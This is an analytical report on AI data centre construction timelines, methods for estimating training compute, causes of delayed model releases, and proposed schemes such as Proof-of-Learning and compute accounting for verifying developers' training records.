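Crusoe took 13 months to open 200 MW at Abilene. Cleanview estimated that if Fermi signed a tenant in April 2026 and built at the same pace, it could open its first buildings in May 2027, about a year late. That is close to a best case, because each further month without a tenant would delay the opening by another month. Even at Crusoe's pace, Fermi has practically no chance of reaching 1 GW by the end of 2026.

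Fermi also complicates attempts to exclude speculative projects by rule. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that a project generally leaves the riskiest stage once it has at least two of land, a power source and permits. By the end of February 2026 Fermi had a site, Siemens turbines and an air permit, so it seems to meet this test. Elsewhere they mention committed tenants, and a rule requiring one would have excluded Fermi from December 2025 onwards.

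### Epoch AI's forecasts for the first gigawatt sites

In its introduction to the data centre hub on 4 November 2025, Epoch AI named the months in which five sites would probably pass 1 GW of total facility power. Outsiders can score these forecasts against Epoch AI's current logs. The logs list IT power, so the scores below use figures converted to total facility power with Epoch AI's usual peak PUE (1.2 for Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, 1.4 for the others).

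| Site | Forecast for 1 GW of facility power | Date reached | Error | 1 GW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 months late | October 2026 |
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | February 2026 | June 2026 | 4 months late | By early December 2026 |
| Fayetteville (Microsoft) | March 2026, "borderline" | Not reached | Wrong about size | Not planned |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | July 2027, projected | 14 months late, if the projection holds | July 2028, projected |
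| Abilene (Oracle) | July 2026 | November 2026, estimated | 4 months late, if the estimate holds | Not planned |

None of the sites had reached 1 GW by the end of its forecast month, which is a poor result for forecasts made only two to eight months ahead. But the three sites that Epoch AI now counts as having passed 1 GW did so within four months of their forecast dates, so its forecasts were still useful for telling which sites would open in 2026.

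There is fairly good evidence for when New Carlisle passed 1 GW. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* lists 910 MW of IT power from 23 March, or about 1.09 GW for the facility. Epoch AI inferred the date from how long earlier buildings had taken, but Cleanview also puts the site past 1 GW in March. The date could still be off by two months because the power measurements are uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the site had about 750 MW of facility power in late December, and if the true figure was 1.4 times that, the site had already passed 1 GW before January.

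Trackers also disagree about the order in which the sites reached 1 GW. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* reports that Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle first, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

Colossus 2 in Memphis passed 1 GW of facility power between April and June. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives 490 MW of IT power in early April and 946 MW (about 1.3 GW of facility power) on 15 June. The June figure combines a company filing with estimates from the cooling equipment and gas turbines. xAI had projected 12 months from the start of construction to 1 GW, and by this count it took about fifteen and a half. Epoch AI has since raised its figure for the site's current IT power to 1,246 MW, which puts IT power above 1 GW as well.

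Microsoft's four buildings in Fayetteville, Georgia, were all running by 14 June, with 636 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*. That is about 760 MW for the facility, or 890 MW using the higher PUE of 1.4. Epoch AI had warned that the site was borderline for 1 GW. The shortfall shouldn't be scored as a delay, because the four buildings are already running and won't reach 1 GW later. Two more buildings are under construction on the campus, but Epoch AI doesn't know whether Microsoft will use them.

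Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, is the worst miss. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* estimates 471 MW of IT power on 31 August, or about 565 MW for the whole facility. Infrared drone video from that day showed hot roof vents on four of six tents at one end of the site, and about 69% of the neighbouring gas plant's capacity in operation. Other tents looked finished but were still waiting for a gas plant. On Epoch AI's current timeline, the site would pass 1 GW of facility power in July 2027. Assuming a peak PUE of 1.4, which may suit some of the rented buildings better, would move that date to January 2027.

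Epoch AI also revises its estimates of what has already happened. Its data from around June listed Prometheus as the world's largest AI data centre on 28 May, with about 760,000 H100-equivalents. The October log gives 419,000 for that time. The earlier figure was in a series labelled "observed". A forecast scored against it would have looked much better than the same forecast scored against the October figure.

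Abilene passes 1 GW of facility power only when seven of its eight buildings are open, so the accuracy of the forecast depends on the last two, whose opening is unconfirmed. If they opened on 1 November, as Epoch AI estimates, the forecast was off by four months.

Epoch AI's estimate was slightly closer for the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which it expected in March 2026 and now dates to 16 April. These results suggest adding a few months to Epoch AI's near-term dates. There are too few results to give a precise correction, and a fixed correction would not have helped at Fayetteville or Prometheus.

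### Delays in autumn 2026

*美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026) relays a Financial Times article of 18 October, which cited a count of at least 47 large US data centre projects that had been delayed or withdrawn, or had failed to win approval, that year. The number across projects of all sizes is probably higher. The count can't be converted into a delay rate, because it combines delayed projects with those that were withdrawn or not approved, and gives no total number of projects for comparison.

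Some of the new problems were at sites belonging to large, experienced companies. The Week reports that Google halted work on two data centres in Finland after local protests led to an environmental review, and that permitting delays had put a Microsoft project in Michigan in doubt. Oracle's force majeure notice at Project Jupiter dates from the same period. These cases weaken the argument that delays mostly affect speculative projects by unknown developers, although three examples can't show how common such problems are among large companies.

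The Week also cites a Bloomberg columnist as saying that first-time developers are building almost half of the US pipeline. If so, an analyst who excludes inexperienced developers leaves out a large part of the market, and AI companies depend on some of them. Anthropic, for instance, has a $45 billion contract with the British company Nscale. According to 정, Anthropic may be able to cancel it if Nscale can't finance its data centre in West Virginia or misses the handover deadline.

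Several promises for 2026 were still open in early December:

| Promise | Made by | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| All eight Abilene buildings complete by the end of the year | Crusoe | Six delivered by 10 September |
| First Shackelford building delivered in late 2026 | Vantage | No power in use in July |
| A 1 GW Prometheus in 2026 | Meta | 471 MW of IT power at the end of August |
| 1 GW of generation at Amarillo by the end of the year | Fermi America | No buildings in April |
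| First 50 MW at San Marcos in the fourth quarter | Cloudburst | Work on the shell not started in June |

Crusoe has the best chance of keeping its promise. Economy Middle East's *Meta unveils multi-billion-dollar plans for Prometheus AI data center* reports that Meta plans to "launch" a 1 GW supercluster in 2026, so whether Meta keeps its promise depends on how that wording is read. Even if both gas plants opened at the end of November, as Epoch AI projected, Prometheus would have only about 811 MW of facility power. Meta could still say it had launched the site, but not that the site had reached 1 GW. Cloudburst will almost certainly be late, because it had not started the shell by June, which left about six months to build and equip it.

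Some of Epoch AI's own forecasts fall due in the same weeks. Around June, it expected the first part of Stargate UAE on 1 December and new buildings at several Google sites in December. It also expected a data centre that QTS is building in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to reach about 990,000 H100-equivalents on 15 November. That would have made it the world's third largest by computing capacity, but it is missing from the top five in Epoch AI's late-November ranking. Either the site is late or Epoch AI has lowered its estimate of the site's capacity.

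## What outsiders can infer about a training run

Once a data centre is running, the number of chips in it limits how soon a training run there could finish. Outsiders can calculate that limit if they know roughly how large the run is. But they usually can't find out how far the run has got, so when a company misses a release date they often can't tell why.

### The earliest possible finish

Four quantities determine the size of a training run:

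FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend a lot of time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts it at around 30–50% for large training runs. An older guide, *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models* by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, recommended assuming 30% for language models.

Suppose a developer wants to do a run of 10²⁷ FLOP on 250,000 H100-equivalents, about as many as the first two Abilene buildings hold. At 30% utilisation, the run takes

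10²⁷ / (250,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3) ≈ 6.7 million seconds, or about 78 days

A run of this size is realistic. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives 10²⁷ FLOP as the pretraining that GPT-5 would have needed if OpenAI had kept scaling up its models at the earlier rate. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text.)

The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

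| Assumptions | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|
| All chips, 30% utilisation | 78 days |
| All chips, 50% utilisation | 47 days |
| Half the chips serve customers, 30% utilisation | 156 days |
| Half the chips serve customers, 50% utilisation | 94 days |
| All chips, 30% utilisation, 16-bit numbers | 156 days |

The last row matters because an H100 is half as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers, but a developer could use 16-bit numbers for some or all of a run.

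Someone testing whether a claim is possible should use the assumptions most favourable to the company. A developer that claimed to have finished this run in 30 days would have needed 78% utilisation, so either it had other chips or the claim is probably false. A forecaster should use less favourable assumptions, because runs rarely have every chip available throughout.

Errors in tracking a data centre's construction lead to errors in estimates of its training runs. When Epoch AI corrected its April count of running buildings at Abilene from four to two, the estimated minimum time for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP there doubled from 39 days to 78.

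The formula can also give the largest run a site could support. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* found that runs were getting about 1.4 times longer each year, but describes runs much longer than a year as unlikely. At 30% utilisation, 250,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. A company that announced a run ten times larger would have to get most of the computing elsewhere.

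These figures all set limits on what is possible, but none measures progress. If the 250,000 H100-equivalents have been running at full power for 78 days, the developer may have finished its run of 10²⁷ FLOP. It may also have started the run a month late, gone back to an old checkpoint after a mistake, or used the chips for something else. The building would give off about the same heat in each case. The developer could also have paused the run for a few weeks, which outsiders can't confirm without its internal records.

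### Estimating a run's size after release

The formula requires the size of the training run, which developers of closed models rarely disclose in advance. After a model is released, analysts can estimate that size in two main ways.

The first is to use the same formula with the hardware and time that the developer reports. OpenAI said, for example, that it had trained an image model called iGPT-L for roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips for one day. Each V100 has a peak speed of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Assuming 30% utilisation, Epoch AI calculated

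2,500 × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

The second method counts the operations:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training data

Outsiders can estimate the compute used in a training run by multiplying the number of parameters, which are the model's weights, by the number of tokens it was trained on, and then by six. Tokens are short pieces of text, and if the developer goes through the data more than once, each pass counts. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, about two to process the token and four to learn from the result. Epoch AI prefers this method when it has enough information, because it doesn't require a guess about utilisation.

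Many large models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and only the active ones count towards training compute. A model with 1.5 trillion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens would need 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP if all its parameters were active, but about 3.4 × 10²⁵ if one in eight were. To estimate compute from a headline parameter count, outsiders therefore also need the active share and the amount of training data.

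Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three levels of confidence, each with a 90% interval:

| Level | Error | Range for an estimate of 10²⁷ FLOP | Effect on the 78 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | 3 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁷ | 26 to 234 days |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ | 8 days to 2 years |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 | 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁸ | 2.5 days to more than 6 years |

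Missing details can matter even for tiny runs. MedBERT's developers reported training the medical language model for one week on one V100 GPU but didn't say which number format they used. That alone could change the estimate of training compute by a factor of four. Epoch AI classes its estimate for GPT-4 as speculative because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time.

When a developer discloses almost nothing about a new model, analysts can try to estimate its training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, they fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute is known. They then read off how much compute would normally produce the new model's scores. Epoch AI allows this estimate to be combined with other evidence, such as how many chips the developer had.

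This method works poorly for the closed models of 2026, which is one reason there are few estimates for them. It needs comparison models that are about as efficient as the new one and whose training compute is known. For the leading models of 2024, Epoch AI could use models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, but there are fewer suitable comparisons if the leading developers all stop publishing figures. The curves also flatten near the top, so a wide range of compute would fit the score of a model that gets almost every question right.

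Prices are another rough clue. OpenAI charged 15 times as much per input token for GPT-4.5 as for the earlier GPT-4o, and 10 times as much per output token. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, thinks this probably reflects the model's size. But a company can charge more for other reasons, and a model's size doesn't show how long the company trained it.

### Why a larger site need not mean a larger run

GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's access to computing grew a lot between the two models. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Someone who had used that budget to predict the size of GPT-5's final training run would have wrongly expected it to be larger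 than GPT-4.5's.

According to Epoch AI, this happened because OpenAI found a cheaper way to improve its models. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for *post-training*, the later stages that refine a model's behaviour. New methods then made post-training far more productive, mainly through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score. In Epoch AI's illustrative, round figures, a developer that might have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance with $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training.

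The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks. Epoch AI's finding about GPT-5 is also an inference, not something OpenAI disclosed. But if it is right, the benchmark method would have ranked the two models' compute in the wrong order, because GPT-5 used less compute but was better at many useful tasks, such as coding.

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because it lacked the time, the post-training data and the computing power for the necessary experiments, while Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Epoch expected these limits to ease and GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but outsiders can't check the forecast without a figure for its training compute, which they can't reliably infer from benchmark scores.

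Even an accurate estimate of a training run's size isn't a good guide to the quality of the model. For example, Epoch AI lists Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth among the models that used more than three times GPT-4's training compute without clearly outperforming competitors' best models.

Experiments take up much of the computing that outsiders might attribute to a flagship run. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, rather than to final training runs or running models for users. Epoch AI expected GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less to train than xAI's Grok 4, which cost about $500 million. That would be less than a tenth of the estimated cost of OpenAI's R&D computing for 2024.

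Reinforcement learning makes training compute even harder to estimate from a formula based on parameters and a fixed amount of data. The model has to produce many attempts at each task, so much of the computation resembles serving customers. In September 2025 Epoch AI cited an estimate that developers could scale up reinforcement learning tenfold every four months, and thought that such growth could last little more than a year. It can also be unclear what counts as part of a run. If a large model generates training data for a smaller one, analysts have to decide whether to include the large model's training in the small one's total.

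A single run can also occupy several sites. Lockwood quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the computing for GPT-4.5 "was not available as part of one cluster", so OpenAI trained it across several. Google did the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Epoch AI. An outsider who calculated the earliest finish date from OpenAI's largest building would have set it too late, while one who added up every site the company used would have set it too early, unless all of them were working on the same run.

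Customer use is the hardest of these to see, but financial filings sometimes help. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, disclosed that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing at the two Colossus sites. If an H100 rents for $2–3 an hour, that would pay for about 570,000 to 860,000 of them around the clock. The real price is unknown, and newer chips may cost less for the same computing, so the payment could buy more computing than this estimate suggests. Either party can end the agreements with 90 days' notice, so xAI's share of the chips could change within a few months.

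### Late chips, late training or a model held back

A company can miss a release date because late chip deliveries delay its data centre, because training takes longer than planned, or because it decides not to release a finished model. Outsiders can often see construction delays. The other two causes look the same from outside, since in both cases the data centre is running and no new model has been released.

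#### GPT-5

Many people expected OpenAI to release GPT-5 as early as November 2023, 21 months before it did. OpenAI hadn't stated that date, so the gap doesn't count as slippage, but it shows how a finished run can go unnoticed. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to build GPT-5. If so, OpenAI completed a very large run and gave the result a lower version number.

A shortage of computing in one place may have contributed, since OpenAI had to train GPT-4.5 across several clusters. The model's performance may have been a bigger problem. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believes OpenAI saw it as worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet. In 2024, outsiders could see only that GPT-5 had not appeared. They could not tell whether the run was late or had finished with a disappointing result, and most of the evidence for a disappointing result appeared after GPT-4.5's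 release.

#### Grok 4.5

Basenor's *Grok V9-Medium (1.5T) Finishes Training, Release in 2-3 Weeks* (2026) reproduces a post from about 25 May 2026 by Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and xAI. Musk said that xAI had finished training V9-Medium, a model with 1.5 trillion parameters, and would release it in two to three weeks, which meant between about 8 and 15 June.

xAI launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This appears to be the model due in June, since xAI trained both with help from the coding company Cursor. If so, the release was 23 to 30 days late.

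Late hardware is an unlikely cause of the delay, because xAI already had a lot of computing power and had finished pretraining. Musk described the model as having "finished training", but in the same post he said that engineers were still fine-tuning it on examples and would start reinforcement learning within days. Those stages may have taken longer than he expected. Grok 4.5 was also SpaceX's first model since it went public and bought Cursor, so the company may have preferred to wait until both were done. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was right.

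Musk has used "training" to mean pre-training, which matters for anyone scoring his claims. In November he wrote of a later model, Grok 4.8, that "Training (aka pre-training) is done", as quoted in The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite*. Grok 4.5 was released about 44 days after the announcement that its training had finished, so a forecaster who took that announcement to mean the model was ready would have been much too early.

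#### Grok 5

Grok 5 has been late for longer. International Business Times UK's *Grok 5 Leak Reveals an AI So Large* gives Musk's first two release dates, and CometAPI, a vendor's website, gives a later target. Willison (2026) quotes the sentence about Grok 5 in SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* reports Musk's latest prediction.

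| Stated | Claim about Grok 5 |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | Release before the end of 2025 |
| By mid-November 2025 | Already in training, with release in the first quarter of 2026 |
| 20 May 2026 | "Currently being trained" at Colossus 2 |
| About August 2026 | Release before the end of 2026 |
| 10 November 2026 | "Should exceed" Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in two or three months |

In January 2026, xAI claimed that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW and planned to expand it to 1.5 GW by April, according to The News International's *Elon Musk’s xAI launches world’s first Gigawatt AI supercluster*. But Epoch AI logged only 490 MW of IT power in early April, or about 690 MW for the whole facility. If xAI meant power in use at that site, it reached neither capacity by the stated date.

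SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended registration statement, defines "gigawatt-scale" as "designed to" generate, transmit or consume about 1 GW, so a site could qualify long before it drew that much power. The document also describes Colossus 2 as a single training cluster with data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, and Southaven, Mississippi. A photograph of one of them would show only part of the hardware available for Grok 5.

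Late hardware may therefore partly explain why xAI missed the first quarter of 2026, but it does not explain the rest of the year well. If the chips at Colossus 2 were about as efficient as those at Abilene, the site had roughly 600,000 H100-equivalents in early April. At 30% utilisation, they could have finished a 10²⁷ FLOP run in about a month.

By 15 June the site's estimated IT power had almost doubled, to 946 MW. From then until Musk's post on 10 November, it could have performed almost 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP if every chip had worked on Grok 5. Even if customers had used half the chips, the rest could have completed more than four runs of 10²⁷ FLOP. Grok 5's size is unknown, so a very large run could have needed all that time. The leaked specifications don't resolve this. They list 6 trillion parameters and 200,000 chips drawing nearly a gigawatt, or almost 5 kW per chip, compared with about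 2.9 kW at Abilene.

The chips were also used for much other work. The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* reports that Anthropic was expanding from the first Colossus site to Colossus 2. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reports that SpaceX released Grok 4.5 in July and Grok 4.6 on 12 August. SpaceX had also finished pretraining Grok 4.8 by November. An image showing the site at full power would have been consistent with any mixture of these workloads.

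The statements about Grok 5's training can't all refer to one short run. Musk described the model as already in training by mid-November 2025, and a SpaceX filing still described it that way six months later. xAI may have been doing one unusually long run, abandoned an early attempt and started again, or used "training" loosely to include earlier experiments and preparation. The filing is better evidence than a post on X because investors can sue over false statements in it, but it doesn't give a start date or indicate how much of the run was complete.

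In November Musk said that xAI had rewritten its software for reinforcement learning and for running models, which "took some extra time". He was explaining the wait for Grok 4.8, but the same engineers and software may well have held up Grok 5. Outsiders could not have detected this cause of delay, because the chips could have been installed and powered throughout.

In early December 2026, xAI could still meet its target of releasing Grok 5 before the end of the year, but Musk's November prediction suggests that it will not. His estimate of two or three months from 10 November points to a date between 10 January and 10 February 2027, more than a year after the original deadline. The prediction is hard to score because he named a rival model for Grok 5 to beat but did not choose a benchmark or promise a release date.

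## Checking a training run from the developer's records

SpaceX did not tell investors how much of Grok 5's training remained, but xAI's own records would show it. Since 2021, researchers have published several methods for an outsider to check such records without repeating the whole run. Some have worked in small experiments, and others exist only as designs.

### What "60% complete" could mean

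A progress figure needs a quantity to measure and a total to compare it with. Suppose a developer plans to use 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to pretrain a model on 40 trillion tokens, and then another 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for reinforcement learning. When the model has processed 24 trillion tokens, the developer announces that the run is 60% complete.

| Measure | Progress | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | 24 of 40 trillion, or 60% of pretraining | Order of the training data, checkpoints |
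| FLOP spent | 3.6 × 10²⁶ of 10²⁷, or 36% | Chip-hours and utilisation, or model size and tokens |
| Stages finished | None of two, or 0% | Training plan, final checkpoint of each stage |
| Target performance | A score of 52 against a target of 80, or 65% | Test results for a saved checkpoint |

The differences affect the forecast finish date. The whole run is 10²⁷ FLOP, the same size as the earlier 78-day example. A forecaster who took the 60% to mean that 60% of the whole run was complete would expect another 31 days, but the FLOP figure implies another 50.

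The FLOP used can overstate progress too, because a developer that repeats a week of training after a fault uses more compute without getting closer to finishing the run.

Performance is the least reliable guide to the time remaining. If the test is multiple choice with four options, guessing alone scores 25 out of 100, and measuring progress from that score lowers the 65% to 49%. Performance also improves more slowly as training goes on, so a model can gain most of the points it needs early and take the rest of the run to gain the others.

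The planned total can also change. If the developer cuts its plan from 40 trillion tokens to 30 trillion, pretraining jumps from 60% to 80% complete without any further training. Construction managers deal with this by freezing a baseline schedule, and a developer could do the same with a training plan. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for enforcing rules on large training runs, suggests that developers commit to their settings and data before they start.

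Developers can commit to a plan without publishing anything by using a *cryptographic hash*, a short string calculated from a file. Anyone who has the file can recalculate the hash, but nobody can feasibly work out the file from the hash or find a different file with the same hash. A developer could give an outsider the hash of its plan in March and reveal the plan in September. The outsider could then recalculate the hash to confirm that the developer hadn't changed the plan.

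The hash of a checkpoint proves that the checkpoint existed by the day the developer handed over the hash. It doesn't show how the developer produced the checkpoint or how much training went into it.

### Rerunning parts of a run

Repeating a training run is the most direct way to check it, but this would cost as much as the original. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check a small part of the run.

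Jia, Yaghini and colleagues designed *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) to let a developer prove that it had trained a model that was later stolen, rather than to check schedules. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, along with the training settings and a list of the data used at each step. It also records hashes of the data, so that it can't invent data later to fit the checkpoints.

The verifier first tests whether the model's starting weights look random. Otherwise, a developer could take a finished model, train it a little more and claim that its random starting weights happened to be good. The verifier then measures how far the weights moved between successive checkpoints and reruns the training segments where they moved most. Genuine training tends to change the weights in small steps, so a large jump is a likely place to find a forgery.

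Shavit adapted this idea for governments that want to check what companies are training. The developer keeps a *training transcript*, which consists of its settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and the checkpoints. The check then works as follows:

1. The developer gives the verifier hashes of the transcript.
2. The verifier chooses which segments to check. A segment is the training between two successive checkpoints.
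3. The developer loads the data and checkpoints for those segments into a *trusted cluster*, a small group of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world.
4. The cluster recalculates the hashes to confirm that the developer has supplied the original files.
5. It reruns each segment from the opening checkpoint and compares the result with the next checkpoint.
6. It outputs only "passed" or "failed", so the verifier never sees the model or the data.

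If the verifier picks segments at random, it can calculate its chance of finding a false one. Let f be the share of segments that are false and k the number the verifier checks. Each check misses with probability 1 − f, so the chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)^k

With 5% of segments false and 60 checked, that is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Smaller falsehoods take many more checks:

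| Share of segments that are false | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Exaggerated progress is fairly easy to catch. A developer that has finished 55% of a run but claims 60% has to invent one in twelve of the segments it reports. Checking 60 segments at random would find at least one invented segment more than 99% of the time. The verifier could improve those odds by focusing on the latest segments, where the invented ones would have to be.

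The formula assumes that a false segment always fails its check. If 5% of segments are false and each fails its check only half the time, 60 checks have a 78% chance of catching at least one, not 95%.

#### What the checks cost

The computing needed to check a run depends on how often the developer saves a checkpoint. If checkpoints divide a 78-day run into 1,000 segments, rerunning 60 of them takes 6% of the original computing. A trusted cluster a tenth the size of the original would need about 47 days. With 10,000 segments, the same cluster could rerun 60 in less than 5 days.

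But the developer would have to store ten times as many checkpoints. At 2 terabytes each, 1,000 checkpoints take up 2 petabytes and 10,000 take up 20 petabytes. The real figures would be higher, because many training methods also keep running totals for every weight, and the verifier needs those to repeat a segment. Shavit expects developers to accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one.

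A verifier can avoid most of the reruns with a test that takes less compute. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) found that immediately after training on a piece of text, a language model predicts that text better than similar text it wasn't trained on, and that this effect then fades. A verifier can therefore test each checkpoint on a small sample of the data the developer says it used just before that checkpoint. If the developer skipped some of that data, the model won't show the usual improvement on it.

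Choi and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. They simulated a developer that skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the data it claimed to have used. By testing just 1% of the data, they could consistently tell honest segments from false ones, even when only a little was missing. This experiment bears most directly on exaggerated progress, because a developer that overstates how many tokens it has processed is claiming data it hasn't used.

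The new tests use an estimated 1.3% of the original training compute, or about one day of a 78-day run on the same chips. They give only an upper limit on how much data the developer skipped, so the verifier still has to rerun a suspicious segment to confirm that something is missing.

Their scheme could also help to date the start of a run. The starting weights and the order of the data both follow from a hash of the dataset combined with a random number, which the developer chooses in the published version. If the verifier instead supplied that number on the day training was due to begin, the run could not have started earlier.

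### Inexact reruns and forged records

Even a correct rerun doesn't reproduce a checkpoint exactly, because tiny hardware differences change the results of some calculations and these changes build up over many steps. The verifier therefore has to accept a rerun that ends close enough to the original.

Choi and colleagues calculate the error by dividing the distance between the original and rerun weights at the end of a segment by the average distance that the two moved from the opening checkpoint. If the original weights moved 100 units, the rerun weights moved 98, and the two ended 3 units apart, the error is 3/99, or about 3%. This would pass if the verifier allows an error of up to 5%.

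That limit is hard to choose because it must be loose enough for honest developers to pass but strict enough to make forgery difficult. Jia and colleagues recommend setting it before verification begins, because the right value depends on the hardware, the model, the data and the spacing of the checkpoints.

The verifier also needs chips similar to the developer's. Shavit suggests building a trusted cluster for each type of AI chip, which could be expensive if developers use several. Choi and colleagues describe a possible alternative. The verifier chooses a segment of the training run, and the developer reruns it on the developer's own chips, saving checkpoints at shorter intervals. The verifier then picks one of those intervals, and they repeat the process until the segment is small enough to check with little compute.

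Forgery is a bigger problem. Jia and colleagues argued that faking a record would take at least as much work as training the model, but later researchers found ways to get false records past the original checks. Choi and colleagues say their tools detect all the practical attacks published by 2023, but they offer no proof that the tools are secure and expect others to find new attacks. The tests can also miss a modest amount of undeclared training confined to a few segments.

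Shavit points out that a developer hiding something is a harder opponent than a thief claiming someone else's model. The developer has the true record to start from and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than it spent on the run. However, the developer has to hand over its hashes before it knows which tests the verifier will use, which helps the verifier.

A developer that wants to look ahead of schedule has little reason to forge training records if the forgery takes a lot of computing, since it could use that computing for the real run. Such a forgery makes more sense for a developer that has promised to stop training and wants to continue in secret.

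Reinforcement learning is another large gap. Choi and colleagues' scheme protects against forged data only if the developer commits to its data in advance, but in reinforcement learning the model generates much of the data during training. A developer could save the model's attempts and let a verifier rerun some of the resulting updates. Because the developer could not commit to those attempts at the start, a forger would have more freedom. In the example of the run that was "60% complete", this gap affects 40% of the planned FLOP.

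### Accounting for every chip-hour

Rerunning segments can confirm a run that the developer has declared, but it can't reveal undeclared runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides verification into two goals. The first is to check that declared uses of computing are as the developer describes them, and the second is to check that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres.

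A verifier needs to meet only the first goal to confirm that a run has reached 60%, but must meet both to confirm that a developer has stopped training or hasn't started.

For a known data centre, the second goal calls for *compute accounting*, which means showing that declared work explains all the site's chip-hours. Take an invented site with 100,000 chips of the kind Epoch AI assumes at Abilene. In a 30-day month, it has 100,000 × 720 = 72 million chip-hours available. The developer declares the following:

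| Declared use | Chips | Hours | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 60,000 | 600 | 36.0 million |
| Serving customers | 20,000 | 720 | 14.4 million |
| Experiments | 10,000 | 720 | 7.2 million |
| Repairs and idle time | 5,000 | 720 | 3.6 million |
| **Total declared** | | | **61.2 million** |
| **Unexplained** | | | **10.8 million** |

15% is unexplained because the developer listed only 95,000 chips and didn't say what the 60,000 pretraining chips did in the last five days of the month. At 30% utilisation, the unexplained chip-hours would allow about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is only 6% of a 10²⁷ FLOP run, but a gap of the same size every month would add up to about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year.

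Even if the hours added up, the developer could hide work inside a declared run. At 30% utilisation, 36 million chip-hours of pretraining should produce about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose the transcript accounts for only 1.3 × 10²⁶. The developer could say that inefficient software had limited utilisation to 20%. But if the true utilisation was 30%, the declared run needed only 24 million chip-hours, and the other 12 million, more than the gap in the table, went to something else. To judge this explanation, the verifier has to know how efficient the run should have been, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

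They also suggest comparing the declared work with readings from sensors such as power meters. Suppose each chip, with its share of the other computing equipment, uses 2 kilowatts when working and 0.6 when idle. If the chips were idle during the 10.8 million unexplained chip-hours, the chips and equipment would use about 124 gigawatt-hours that month. If the chips were working, the total would be about 139, or 12% more.

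An accurate meter could easily detect that difference. Predicting the 124 is harder, because different workloads draw different amounts of power and few run at the maximum all month. A 12% error in the prediction would be enough to hide the extra work. Baker and colleagues also count this kind of prediction among the unsolved problems.

The calculation also depends on the number of chips. If the site really had 110,000, another 7.2 million chip-hours would be missing from the accounts. Shavit proposes an international directory to track each AI chip from the factory to its owner, with inspectors checking the serial numbers of a random sample. Even a perfect account of one site would not cover training at a site the verifier doesn't know about.

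### Recording traffic and chip activity

The figures in a compute account come from the developer, so a verifier would want some records that the developer can't edit. Researchers have proposed collecting them from the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world, or from its chips.

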